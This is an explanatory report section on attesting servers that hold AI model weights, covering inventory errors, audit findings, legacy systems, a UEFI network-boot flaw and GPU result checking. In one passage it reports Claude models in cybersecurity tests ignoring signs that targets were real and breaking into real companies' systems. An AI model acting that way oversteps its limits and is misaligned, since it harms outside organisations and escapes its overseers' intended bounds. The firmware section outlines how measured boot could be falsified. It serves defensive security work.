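Microsoft's *Advance Zero Trust for AI*, from June 2026, applies zero trust mainly to AI agents and software development. Its principles are to verify explicitly, give each user or program the least privilege it needs, and assume that a breach has happened. Microsoft, which sells many products for this work, has added AI checks to its tool for assessing an organisation's security settings, and its planning workshop now includes 91 tasks for securing software development. The announcement doesn't mention hardware attestation, so it is little help in deciding which server should receive a key.

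The guidance is more useful once the model is running. The hospital's server could meet every condition in the developer's rule even if an AI agent on it has permission to read every patient's record. Under the least-privilege principle, the hospital would let the agent read only the records it needs for its current task, and would check that permission separately from the state of the server.

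## What inventory errors do to verification

The developer's rule for releasing the key starts with the inventory, so a wrong entry can change the decision even when every signature is valid. The error may keep the key from a legitimate server or give it to one that shouldn't have it. It may also leave a server in use that no verifier ever contacts.

### Kinds of error and their effects

| Error | Wrongful refusal | Wrongful access | Never checked |
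|---|---|---|---|
| Machine missing from the inventory | When it requests a key | No | If the verifier contacts only listed machines |
| Retired machine still marked "in service" | No | If someone else gets hold of the machine | No |
| Two records for one machine | If the verifier reads the outdated record | If staff retire one record and the other stays active | No |
| Wrong owner or location | If the record places an approved machine somewhere unapproved | If a machine that someone sold or moved still appears to be in an approved place | If two teams each think the other is responsible |
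| Swapped part not recorded | When the new part sends evidence | If the removed part stays approved | No |
| Outdated reference value | After a legitimate update | If a version with a known flaw stays on the list | No |

Operators usually notice a wrongful refusal quickly, because the model stops working and somebody complains. A retired server that can still get keys, or a server that no verifier contacts, causes no such complaints. Operators therefore tend to fix the less dangerous errors, while the more dangerous ones can build up for months in an inventory that seems to work well.

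If a network blocks unlisted devices, as NSA recommends, a device missing from the inventory will be refused access, and someone will notice. But a server that already holds a copy of the weights doesn't need to request the key again, so the key server may never detect it.

### A fleet of 10,000 servers

In an invented example, the developer's models run on 10,000 servers at many sites. The inventory omits 300 of these servers and still lists 200 retired ones, so it has 9,900 entries.

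| Group | Number | In the inventory? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with current reference values | 9,205 | Yes | Pass |
| Unaltered, with outdated reference values | 485 | Yes | Fail |
| Altered by an attacker | 10 | Yes | Fail |
| In use but unlisted | 300 | No | No check |
| Retired but still listed | 200 | Yes | No evidence arrives |

A dashboard that divides passing servers by inventory entries shows a pass rate of 93.0% (9,205 / 9,900), but 92.05% of the real servers passed (9,205 / 10,000).

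The two figures are close only because the errors partly cancel out. Missing servers make the total too small, and retired ones make it too large. If the inventory had kept 300 retired records instead of 200, the dashboard would have shown the correct figure, exactly 92.05%, even though the inventory contained 600 errors. A plausible percentage is therefore weak evidence that the inventory is right.

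Neither percentage gives the share of servers in good condition. The 485 servers with outdated reference values are unaltered, so at least 9,690 of the 10,000 are fine. The true share is between 96.9% and 99.9%, depending on how many of the 300 unlisted servers, which nobody checked, are altered. If attackers altered unlisted servers as rarely as listed ones, probably none of the 300 would be altered. But an unlisted server is less likely to receive updates, so the developer shouldn't assume that the rates are the same.

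### When most alarms are false

The fleet produces 495 alarms, of which 10, or 2.0%, are real. If each alarm takes 20 minutes to investigate, staff spend 165 hours finding the 10 altered servers. After dozens of alarms in a row turn out to be routine updates, staff may be tempted to approve the rest without reading them.

Approving all the alarms would raise the dashboard's figure from 93.0% to 98.0%, which would look like an improvement even though staff would have approved all ten altered servers. Investigating 50 alarms at random and approving the others would not be much better, because staff would find one of the ten on average.

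Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar problem in model training. The company's automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company says that by spring 2026 problems were appearing faster than it could filter or fix them, though it doesn't blame the dismissals on tiredness. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

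Grouping the alarms by the measurement that failed is quicker. If one firmware update caused the 485 false alarms, servers of the same model will report the same new hash. Staff can check that hash once against the manufacturer's signed manifest and clear the mismatch for all of them. They should clear only that mismatch, not the whole server, because an altered server may also have received the update.

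### How Google merged its device records

Google's engineers ran into many of these errors while building BeyondCorp. Their accounts from 2016 and 2019 describe the practical difficulties unusually well, although they concern employees' devices, not AI servers.

By 2016, according to *BeyondCorp*, Google's inventory combined more than 15 data sources, which together sent about three million changes a day. It was often unclear which records described the same computer. The asset system stored an asset number and a serial number, the system holding disk-encryption keys stored the hard drive's serial number, and the certificate authority stored a certificate's fingerprint. In some cases, Google could connect these records only after a program on the computer reported several identifiers together.

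Repairs also caused trouble because technicians moved parts between computers, and one record could end up with data about two machines. Software couldn't always separate the two, so someone might have to compare asset tags with motherboard serial numbers by hand. McDonald and Harl (2019) add in *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* that supposedly unique serial numbers occasionally appeared twice, and that the number on a label could differ from the one stored in the device.

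Google used a certificate as each device's lasting identity, so a device with a new certificate counted as a new device, even if nothing else about it had changed. If the same certificate appeared on two devices whose other identifiers didn't match, the system reduced the devices' access. An AI server's chip IDs can serve a similar purpose. They have the advantage that the manufacturer vouches for them with a signature, but they change when someone replaces the processors.

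A tiny fraction of mismatched records could lock hundreds or even thousands of employees out of their applications, so Google put fake devices into the live system and checked that each one received the expected level of access. A developer could do the same with a fake server marked as retired, which should never qualify for a key.

Google also tried to stop errors from entering the inventory. It audited the whole fleet before BeyondCorp took effect and ran smaller audits regularly afterward. Where they could, staff used barcode scanners and digital manifests instead of typing, and a new device couldn't get its operating system until its record was correct. The engineers wrote in 2016 that their data was more accurate than ever, but they gave no error rate, so it is hard to judge how much each measure helped.

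### Gaps that auditors have found

Government audits provide some numbers on inventory errors. The NARA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NARA's Information Technology Inventory* (2026) examined the equipment records of the US National Archives. GAO's *DOD Financial Management* (2026) describes visits to contractors that hold Air Force equipment. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA, 2026) examined the inventory of data stores at the IRS, the US tax agency.

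| Auditor | What the auditor examined | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| NARA Office of Inspector General | Over 25,000 equipment records | Over 2,500 had no asset tag; over 19,000 (78%) had no assigned user |
| GAO | 96 items at a site in Florida | 18 not found (19%) |
| GAO | 104 items at a site in Texas | 58 not found (56%) |
| GAO | 187 records at a missile manufacturer's site | None |
| TIGTA | 187 data stores | 146 not yet in the inventory (78%) |

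These figures measure different things, and none of them is an error rate for AI servers. A blank user field may be harmless for a server that many people share. A missing asset tag is worse, because staff then struggle to match the record to a physical machine. The archives' list also included former employees and virtual machines, which an official said didn't belong there.

GAO's results show that the accuracy of records can depend on the system that holds them. The Air Force's accurate and inaccurate records came from different systems, and the system with the inaccurate records had no serial numbers. If a contractor had several identical items and returned one, the Air Force couldn't tell which record to update.

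TIGTA's *The IRS Made Some Progress Implementing Effective Protection for the Platform* (2025) compared the IRS's inventory of one group of servers with the results of vulnerability scans. The inventory lacked production machines that the scans had found, and it marked some machines "in use" that were in storage or retired. The public version leaves out the numbers. TIGTA warns that these errors may lead staff to overlook the affected servers when they decide which flaws to fix first.

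At both agencies, the errors followed a move between inventory systems. The National Archives' previous contractor handed over incomplete data in 2022, and nobody checked it in time. IRS managers blamed a recent migration. A developer who changes inventory software should therefore compare the old and new records with the machines themselves before using the new records to release keys.

An organization also needs to be able to find out who changed a record. The news site MeriTalk reports that the IRS moved its asset-management system to a cloud platform in November 2024, but the system's activity logs never reached the agency's central log store. The staff in charge of that store told auditors they hadn't known the system existed. When logs are missing from the central store, someone could change a server's status from "retired" to "in service" with less chance of detection.

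Duplicates can be common too. In 2020 GAO reported on a federal programme that collects security data from civilian agencies. At one agency, the programme's monitoring tools gave at least two identifiers to about 40% of the hardware on the network. Data quality was still a problem in 2025, when seven of 23 agencies told GAO that they had to correct data by hand, according to ExecutiveGov.

### An AI inventory with a limited scope

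An inventory can be accurate about everything it lists and still leave out a whole category. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that the Defense Department's first inventory of its AI activities excluded classified work. Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) adds that it left out projects paid for from operations and maintenance accounts, because the department couldn't yet track its AI budgets in that much detail. The inventory listed 685 projects in April 2021, according to *Zero Trust for AI Systems* (2026).

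Operations and maintenance money generally pays for running systems already in service, so the count probably missed some of the AI that the department was using, which is the part most in need of attestation. The count was also a list of projects, and one project may use hundreds of servers or none, so nobody could have used the list to find the machines that held a particular model.

GAO recommended a plan for completing the inventory and has since marked that recommendation as implemented, so the 2021 count is weak evidence of the state of the department's records today. The general problem remains, because an organisation's claim to have attested "all" of its AI systems covers only the systems it decided to count.

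### Test environments that were connected by mistake

A record can also be wrong about a machine's surroundings. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions for each test stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet. An outside company, Irregular, had built them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about the connection.

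The false record was only part of the cause. Anthropic also found that the models had disregarded evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. But the models could not have reached those systems if the environments had matched their description.

| Fact | What people believed or the model was told | What was true | Would measuring the software have shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|
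| Internet access | None | Open | Not if the error was in the network or the host's settings |
| Owner of the target | A fictional company | In one test, the model attacked a real company with the same name | No |
| Runs that might have had internet access | About 141,000 | More than that | No |

Attestation could have confirmed which model was running and which program controlled the test, but it would not normally cover a router or firewall elsewhere on the network. Even if the faulty setting had been in a measured file, the file's hash would have matched a reference value copied from the same faulty environment.

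Testers can check directly whether an environment is cut off from the internet by trying to reach an outside address from inside it before the test begins. Anthropic says that carefully validating every internet path would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It admits it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration, and now asks its partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation. The hospital could test its server's outgoing connections in the same way. A failed attempt shows only that one route was closed at that moment, so the hospital would also need to try other routes and keep monitoring the server's traffic.

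The last row of the table is a case of missing entries. In July, Anthropic used an AI agent to search for runs that might have had internet access, and the agent missed some. Staff noticed the missing runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The fourth incident was among those runs.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for traces of internet use, such as public network addresses, whether or not anyone thought those runs had been online. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. It was a better check than the July review because it depended less on beliefs about which runs had been online.

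### Comparing independent sources

An organisation can look for servers missing from its inventory in a similar way, by comparing the inventory with a list from a different source. TIGTA found unlisted servers using only the IRS's own scan results. Google studied its network traffic before changing its access rules and found services still running that staff had supposedly shut down.

Two lists can also give an estimate of how many servers are missing from both. Suppose a network scan of the example fleet finds 9,000 servers, of which 8,730 are in the inventory. The other 270 are new discoveries. Since the inventory contains 97% of the servers that the scan found (8,730 / 9,000), it may contain about 97% of all servers. It lists 9,700 real ones, so the estimated total is

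9,700 / 0.97 = 10,000 servers.

The inventory and the scan together account for 9,700 + 270 = 9,970, which leaves about 30 that are in neither. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

The estimate is right only if the scan is as likely to find servers missing from the inventory as those listed in it. In practice, unlisted servers are often harder to find. A server set up in secret may be missing from the inventory and hidden from the scan for the same reason, so the real number is likely to be higher than 30. If the scanner takes its list of addresses from the inventory, it may find no unlisted servers, and the calculation would wrongly suggest that the inventory was complete.

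BeyondCorp checked its data sources for conflicts instead of treating any one as correct, and it could require consistent data for a high level of access. The same rule makes sense for model keys. If records list a server in two locations, operators can withhold its key until someone finds out where the server is.

### Expiry dates

The developer could also make every entry expire after, say, 90 days unless someone confirms it. If staff confirm entries honestly, the records of all 200 retired servers will stop counting as "in service" within 90 days, including those of any servers that a new owner could still switch on.

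Expiry causes some wrongful refusals. If staff forget to confirm 1% of the 9,700 real servers, those 97 machines lose access to new keys. A warning a few weeks before the expiry date would prevent many of these refusals. Expiry also doesn't help with the 300 unlisted servers, because they have no entries to expire.

Renewing a server's inventory entry should require a recent inspection or a signed statement from the person responsible for the server. The server's own evidence shouldn't renew the entry, just as it shouldn't set the server's expected values. The National Archives' experience suggests that the developer also has to name who does the work. The Archives' policy called for monthly comparisons between the list of departing employees and the equipment they had returned, but these weren't done. The written procedures didn't explain how to do them, and nobody had assigned them to the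 contractor.

### Staged updates of reference values

The 485 false alarms have an easier remedy. Suppose they all came from one firmware update that went out before anyone had added its hash to the reference values. If staff had updated 10 servers first and waited for their evidence, they would have had 10 false alarms instead of 485. They could then have checked the new hash against the manufacturer's manifest, added it to the reference values and updated the rest. The 10 altered servers would have brought the total to 20 alarms, half of them real.

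Google releases changes to its employees' computers in stages and chooses some of the early recipients at random, according to McDonald and Harl. For firmware, the first group should include servers of every model in the fleet, because each model may need a different file with a different hash.

Staging an update weakens security because the verifier accepts both the old and new versions for longer. An attacker who blocks the update on one server can keep using a flaw in the old version while the server still passes verification. The developer should therefore set a date at the start for withdrawing the old value, and allow less time if the update fixes a serious flaw. Some servers will miss the date because no update exists for them, which is a general problem with old systems.

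### Physical spot checks

GAO's auditors chose items from the Air Force's records and looked for them at the contractors' sites. They also chose items at the sites and looked for them in the records. The two checks find different errors. In the example fleet, looking for 100 randomly chosen inventory entries has about an 87% chance of finding at least one entry for a retired server. Checking 100 randomly chosen machines in the server rooms against the inventory has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that isn't listed.

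Inspectors can choose only from rooms they know about, so these checks won't find a server in a building that nobody mentioned. The checks are also a poor way to find attacks, because a random sample of 100 servers has only about a 10% chance of including any of the ten altered servers, and those look like any other server from the outside.

The inspector should choose the sample without advance notice, or a dishonest site could prepare the machines that will be checked. At the rack, the inspector should also request fresh evidence from the server and compare the chip IDs in it with the record. An inspector who read only the label would approve a server whose processors had come from another machine.

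## Old and unpatched systems

Even an accurate inventory will list machines that can't pass the developer's check, or that pass it but are still unsafe. People call many of these machines "legacy" systems, a term that covers four different problems.

| Problem | Example in an AI deployment | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware can't attest | A clinic transcribes consultations on an old workstation with no TPM or TEE | Nothing |
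| The hardware attests only part of the system | A university runs a model on a new processor with TDX and GPUs older than NVIDIA's Hopper generation | The virtual machine's launch state, but nothing about the GPUs |
| The hardware attests correctly to vulnerable firmware | The hospital's AI server reports motherboard firmware 3.2, which has a serious flaw | That the flawed version is installed |
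| An old system feeds or manages an attested server | The hospital's AI server reads patient records from a database that no longer gets security updates | The AI server's state, but nothing about the database |

Of these problems, only vulnerable firmware can affect a new, fully equipped server overnight, as happened to many servers in October 2026.

### A flaw in the network-boot code

Most server makers build their start-up firmware from EDK II, an open-source code base maintained by the TianoCore project. On 22 October 2026 TianoCore disclosed CVE-2026-97631, a memory error in EDK II's driver for network boot. Network boot lets a machine load its operating system from another computer. Quarkslab, a security company, explains that it is popular in data centres because hundreds or thousands of machines may need the same software. AI clusters often have this many machines that need the same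 software.

Google and Anthropic have traced the UEFI flaw to April 2008, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). Early reports had called it 16 years old. TianoCore rates the flaw's severity at 9.5 out of 10.

An attacker can crash a machine without a password by reaching it over the network during the short period when it is network-booting. To run code, the attacker must also know which firmware build the machine uses. TecnoAndroid's *UEFI, falla da 9,5 su 10 in TianoCore EDK II* quotes a researcher as saying that each model, version and configuration needs its own version of the attack. An attacker targeting a cluster of identical servers would avoid most of that work. The technology site Hackaday points out that this flaw does not affect machines that boot only from their own disks.

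In a laboratory test, Google's researchers used the flaw to switch off the firmware's signature checks in memory. The machine then started an unsigned operating system even though Secure Boot was still enabled.

Measured boot may not reveal such an attack either. An early part of the firmware records the firmware's hash before the network driver runs, and this hash is correct because the attacker hasn't changed anything yet. Once the attacker takes over the driver, their code can control every later measurement. In the earlier toy example, the altered kernel has a measurement of 31, which leaves the register at 42. The attacker's code can load that kernel but send the TPM the approved value, 30, and write 30 in the event log. The register then ends at 35, and the TPM signs it.

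Google tested only Secure Boot, but code with this much control should also be able to produce a false TPM quote. TecnoAndroid's *Firmware UEFI, falla nascosta da 16 anni espone i server* likewise warns that TPM measurements may miss a temporary change in memory. The attack code runs only once, but according to Infobae's *Investigadores de Google y Anthropic detectaron falla de seguridad* (2026), it can install other malware that runs at every start.

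A confidential virtual machine is less exposed, because the processor measures it without relying on the motherboard's firmware. The flaw alone shouldn't give an attacker the hospital's weights. But virtual machines often use firmware from EDK II too, so one that boots over the network could have the same flaw inside its protected memory. An attacker who gained lasting control of the host's firmware and hypervisor would also have much of the access needed for the Mior attack.

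### Setting a minimum version

The attacker can't remove the firmware's own hash from the TPM, because software can only extend a register. This makes it useful to require a minimum firmware version. If version 3.3 of the hospital's firmware contains the fix, the minimum would be 3.3.

| Server | Firmware in the evidence | If the verifier accepts 3.2 and 3.3 | If the verifier accepts only 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
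| Not updated, never attacked | 3.2 | Pass | Refuse |
| Not updated, attacked during boot | 3.2 | Pass | Refuse |
| Updated | 3.3 | Pass | Pass |

A verifier that still accepts version 3.2 can't distinguish the first two servers. Removing 3.2 from the reference values excludes both, but not a server on which the attacker has already installed altered firmware that records the hash of 3.3. That attack is harder if the hardware checks the first piece of firmware before running it.

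The developer can't require version 3.3 until it exists, and the fix has to pass through several organisations first.

1. TianoCore added the fix to EDK II on 15 October, according to Clubic's *Une faille critique vieille de 16 ans menace des serveurs*.
2. Firmware companies such as AMI, Insyde and Phoenix add it to their own products.
3. Server makers adapt and test the new firmware for each model.
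4. The hospital installs the update and restarts the server.
5. The developer obtains the new reference value, then withdraws the old one.

IlSoftware.it's *Secure Boot, Google e Anthropic scoprono una falla UEFI* reports that HPE and Supermicro have released updates for several models, while progress at other makers varies. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

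The researchers had planned to keep the flaw secret until January 2027 to allow for this delay. But in September AMI published a proposed fix, which revealed where the error was. Attackers could therefore study the flaw before most owners had an update to install. HD Moore expects the flaw to survive indefinitely in systems that no longer get support.

Until the update arrives, the developer could accept 3.2 only on servers with network boot turned off. The developer can confirm this from the evidence if the firmware measures that setting before it starts the network driver. Otherwise, the developer has to rely on the hospital's statement that network boot is off.

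### Cutting off customers or accepting old machines

*SGX.Fail* (van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, 2022) describes two commercial products whose developers faced the same choice. Secret Network, a blockchain, used Intel's SGX to keep transactions private, and PowerDVD used it to protect the keys for playing high-definition films. Both products relied on computers whose owners had to install security updates themselves, often after a long wait for the manufacturer to release them.

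Refusing every outdated computer would have cut off many users, but accepting them let in machines with publicly known flaws. The researchers concluded that slow, manual updates had pushed both vendors to compromise on security. The researchers also extracted Secret Network's master key, which could decrypt private transactions across the whole network.

Model weights have the same weakness, because one outdated server that receives the key can leak the weights that all the others protect. But a developer with a few hundred business customers can phone them, lend them a server or agree on a date for an update, while the seller of a film player can't do this for millions of households. Enforcing a strict minimum version is therefore more practical for valuable weights than it was for those products.

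### More patches and more approved versions

Security fixes are also arriving faster. Hackaday reports that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, up from nearly 1,000 in September, and had fixed over 4,000 so far that year. Microsoft attributes the volume to AI-assisted searches for flaws.

Microsoft combines many fixes into one update, so this doesn't mean 1,400 new reference values. But fixing a single flaw can require many new versions. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a November flaw in Java's runtime, the program that runs Java software. The fix requires replacing the runtime everywhere, including inside every container image. A developer with 40 images that contain it would need 40 new images, each with its own hash.

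The number of versions in use depends on how often updates come out and how long they take to reach every machine:

versions in use ≈ 1 + (time to update the fleet / time between updates)

If a fleet takes 180 days to update and a new version comes out every 90 days, about 3 versions will be in use at once. With a new version every 30 days, there will be about 7. For 8 server models with 3 firmware components each, the list of accepted values grows from 72 to 168. The developer should approve each component's versions separately, because 3 components with 7 versions each can form 343 combinations on every model.

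A backlog builds up when updates arrive faster than staff can test them. Suppose a team can test 10 updates a month and 12 arrive. After a year, 24 are waiting, so a new one waits about 2.4 months if the team works in order. As the wait grows, the developer either accepts old versions for longer or refuses more servers.

Fixes are harder to test when they are bundled with other changes. Eclypsium, a firmware security company, says in its podcast that an organisation may have to install a broad upgrade to fix a few flaws, and that the upgrade can change settings or cause compatibility problems.

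Testing the most dangerous flaws first helps. By mid-October that year, CISA had added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its catalogue of flaws known to be under attack. But the catalogue is incomplete. VulnCheck, which sells its own data on exploited flaws, examined 181 flaws in network edge devices that attackers were known to have exploited in 2025. More than three-quarters were missing from the catalogue.

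Old versions can also remain trusted after a fix exists. In June 2026, CERT/CC's *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* warned that Secure Boot would keep accepting certain old bootloaders on each machine until the machine received an updated list of forbidden ones.

### Old systems around an attested server

The hospital's AI server can be fully up to date and still depend on outdated systems. If an intruder deletes an allergy from an old patient database, the correct model will read the false record and may recommend a dangerous drug. An intruder on an administrator's old computer may find the password for the AI server's management controller. An outdated gateway can give outsiders a way into the hospital's network. The AI server's attestation evidence wouldn't reveal any of these problems.

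Such dependencies are hard to remove because organisations keep important systems for decades. In July 2025 GAO identified the 11 critical US federal systems most in need of modernisation. Eight used outdated programming languages, four had unsupported hardware or software, and seven had known security vulnerabilities. These proportions don't describe federal systems in general, because GAO selected the worst cases, and it didn't examine connections to AI. But an agency that wants an AI model to answer questions about benefits or taxes may have to connect it to a system like these.

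CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-02, issued on 5 February 2026, deals with old edge devices, such as firewalls, routers and VPN gateways. It applies to US civilian agencies.

| Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Update supported devices that run unsupported software | Immediately |
| Find devices on CISA's end-of-support list and report them | 3 months (May 2026) |
| Remove the listed devices that have lost support | 12 months (February 2027) |
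| Remove other edge devices that have lost support | 18 months (August 2027) |
| Set up a continuing process for finding such devices | 24 months (February 2028) |

The order addresses a weakness, since nearly half of the 181 flaws in VulnCheck's study affected devices that no longer had support. It doesn't cover private hospitals, and even at a federal hospital it wouldn't require replacing an old patient database behind the firewall.

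### Attestation keys built into chips

A server can also become outdated because of its cryptography. The evidence described so far relies mainly on two older signature schemes, RSA and ECDSA.

| Evidence | Usual signature scheme | Where trust in the signing key comes from |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | ECDSA, 384-bit | AMD derives the key from the chip's secrets and firmware version |
| Intel TDX | ECDSA, 256-bit | A key derived from the chip's secrets certifies the key that signs |
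| NVIDIA Hopper GPU | ECDSA, 384-bit | A private key burned into the GPU certifies the key that signs |
| TPM 2.0 | RSA or ECDSA | The manufacturer certifies a key embedded in the TPM |

A powerful enough quantum computer could work out an RSA or ECDSA private key from the public key in a certificate. The computer's owner could then sign false evidence for any chip, or make a certificate for a chip that doesn't exist. In December 2026, US officials urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

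For a model's developer, the most urgent change is to the channel that carries the decryption key, because an attacker can record that traffic today and decrypt it years later, when the weights may still be valuable. Software updates at both ends of the channel can usually fix this. Signatures are much harder to replace, but replacing them is less urgent because a signature forged in 2035 can't change whether the key server released the key in 2026.

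Nobody can rewrite a secret that the factory fused into a chip, but the secret may still be usable. If it is a random number, new firmware could in principle derive a post-quantum key from it. The manufacturer would have to certify that key, which it could do safely if it had kept a record of the secret. NVIDIA's GPUs are harder to upgrade because their fused secret is itself an ECDSA key. New firmware could create a post-quantum key and sign it with the old one, but that signature would be convincing only until someone could forge ECDSA signatures, so the manufacturer would have to certify the new keys before then.

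The code that checks firmware is another obstacle. If a chip's read-only start-up code accepts only RSA or ECDSA signatures, an attacker who works out the manufacturer's signing key can install malicious firmware, and no update can change that start-up code.

New chips can avoid this problem. Le Goff reports in *Pixel 11* that, according to the developers of the GrapheneOS operating system, Google's phone requires both an ECDSA signature and a post-quantum SLH-DSA signature for its low-level firmware. This protects the phone's start-up process, but it doesn't show that the phone, or any server, has post-quantum attestation keys.

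Even a chip with a key suitable for post-quantum signatures would need a new report format. AMD's report reserves 512 bytes for the signature, while a signature in ML-DSA-65, a common post-quantum scheme, takes 3,309 bytes. Verifiers would need updates too. An owner can't make any of these changes without the manufacturer, so a buyer who expects to keep a server for ten years should ask the manufacturer for a written upgrade plan. Otherwise, developers may stop accepting the server's signatures while it still works.

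### Workarounds

An owner can add a TPM to an old server if the motherboard has a connector and its firmware records measurements. The developer could then check which software started, but still couldn't verify the contents of memory or the state of the GPUs. The TPM can't hide memory from the server's administrator. It may also need updates. Google Cloud's *GCP-2026-054* (2026) describes a flaw, announced in August, in the reference code for TPM 2.0.

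A gateway is a newer, attested machine placed in front of an old one. The hospital could put one between its patient database and the AI server to allow only certain queries, block changes and log every request. This limits what an intruder on either side can do to the other. The gateway can prove that a record came from the database, but not that the record is true.

Isolation lets fewer people reach an old system. For the network-boot flaw, IlSoftware.it recommends restricting network boot and separating the networks used to install servers. The hospital could also keep the AI server's management controller on a network that ordinary computers can't reach. Isolation doesn't verify the old machine's state, and the isolation itself is unverified unless someone tests it regularly. The incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show how a supposedly closed environment can be open without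 anyone noticing.

The hospital can also use the old machine for less sensitive work, such as running a freely available model to draft public leaflets. An intruder would gain no secret weights or patient records. But nobody can verify that the machine runs the intended model or returns the model's answers unaltered, so a person should check the leaflets. The machine also needs a separate network, or an intruder could use it to reach more valuable systems.

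Replacement is the only one of these options that removes the old hardware, and it is the best choice for a server that holds valuable weights. It costs money and may interrupt a service, so owners tend to delay it. Extended support, such as the free Windows 10 updates Microsoft now offers until October 2027, can make delay easier. The new server still needs a full attestation and inventory check, and neither would detect false data or unsafe settings copied from the old one.

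### Checking an untrusted GPU's results

The university in the first table has a processor that can attest and GPUs that can't. It could run the whole model on the processor, but that would be slow. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes VeriAttn, a system in which the GPU does most of the computation and a TEE on the processor checks the results.

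Checking can be much cheaper than repeating the calculation. Suppose the GPU has to multiply two small matrices, or tables of numbers:

| First matrix | Second matrix | Correct product |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 |

The TEE picks two secret numbers, say 2 and 1. It multiplies the second matrix by them, which gives 5 × 2 + 6 × 1 = 16 and 7 × 2 + 8 × 1 = 22. It multiplies the first matrix by those results and gets 60 and 136. Then it multiplies the GPU's answer by the secret numbers. The correct answer also gives 60 and 136, but if the GPU's answer contained 23 where it should contain 22, the first total would be 61.

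The numbers must stay secret from the GPU, because a GPU with access to them could return 18 and 24 in the top row, which also gives 60. For two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the full calculation takes a billion multiplications and this check takes about three million.

VeriAttn applies a version of this check to attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the ones before it. Attention also requires calculating exponentials, which the matrix check can't handle. To check these, Chen and colleagues use the fact that multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. If the inputs are 1 and 2 and the TEE's secret weights are 3 and 2, the TEE raises the GPU's two answers to the powers 3 and 2, multiplies the results and takes the natural logarithm. This should give 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7. The TEE then calculates one logarithm instead of a row of exponentials.

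GPUs round their results, so the TEE has to allow small differences. The researchers set the limit at twice the largest error they saw in normal runs. They then altered results by about 1% or more in 1,000 trials of each check. The TEE caught every alteration and rejected none of the 1,000 normal runs. But the alterations were random, and an attacker might design smaller ones that stay within the limit.

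These are the times for a model with 14 billion parameters:

| Calculation | Checking it in the TEE | Repeating it in the TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentials, 6,000-token prompt | 0.12 seconds | 2.34 seconds |
| Matrix product, 6,000-token prompt | 0.036 seconds | 0.41 seconds |
| Exponentials, one new token after 10,000 | 0.45 milliseconds | 7.34 milliseconds |
| Matrix product, one new token after 10,000 | 0.27 milliseconds | 3.73 milliseconds |

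With a 6,000-token prompt, VeriAttn produced the first token 3.1 to 5.2 times as fast as running the whole model in the TEE. It was 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast as an earlier method that also shares the work with a GPU. The paper doesn't compare it with an ordinary, unchecked GPU, so the university couldn't tell from these results how much speed it would lose. The tests used a recent GPU, the NVIDIA H20. An older GPU with a slower connection to the processor might do worse.

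VeriAttn leaves the weights and prompts unencrypted on the GPU, and the researchers say that combining their method with existing ways of hiding them remains an unsolved problem. The university could use VeriAttn to get trustworthy answers from a public model about public documents. But the hospital couldn't use it for patient records on a GPU it doesn't trust, and the developer shouldn't send such a machine the key to its weights.
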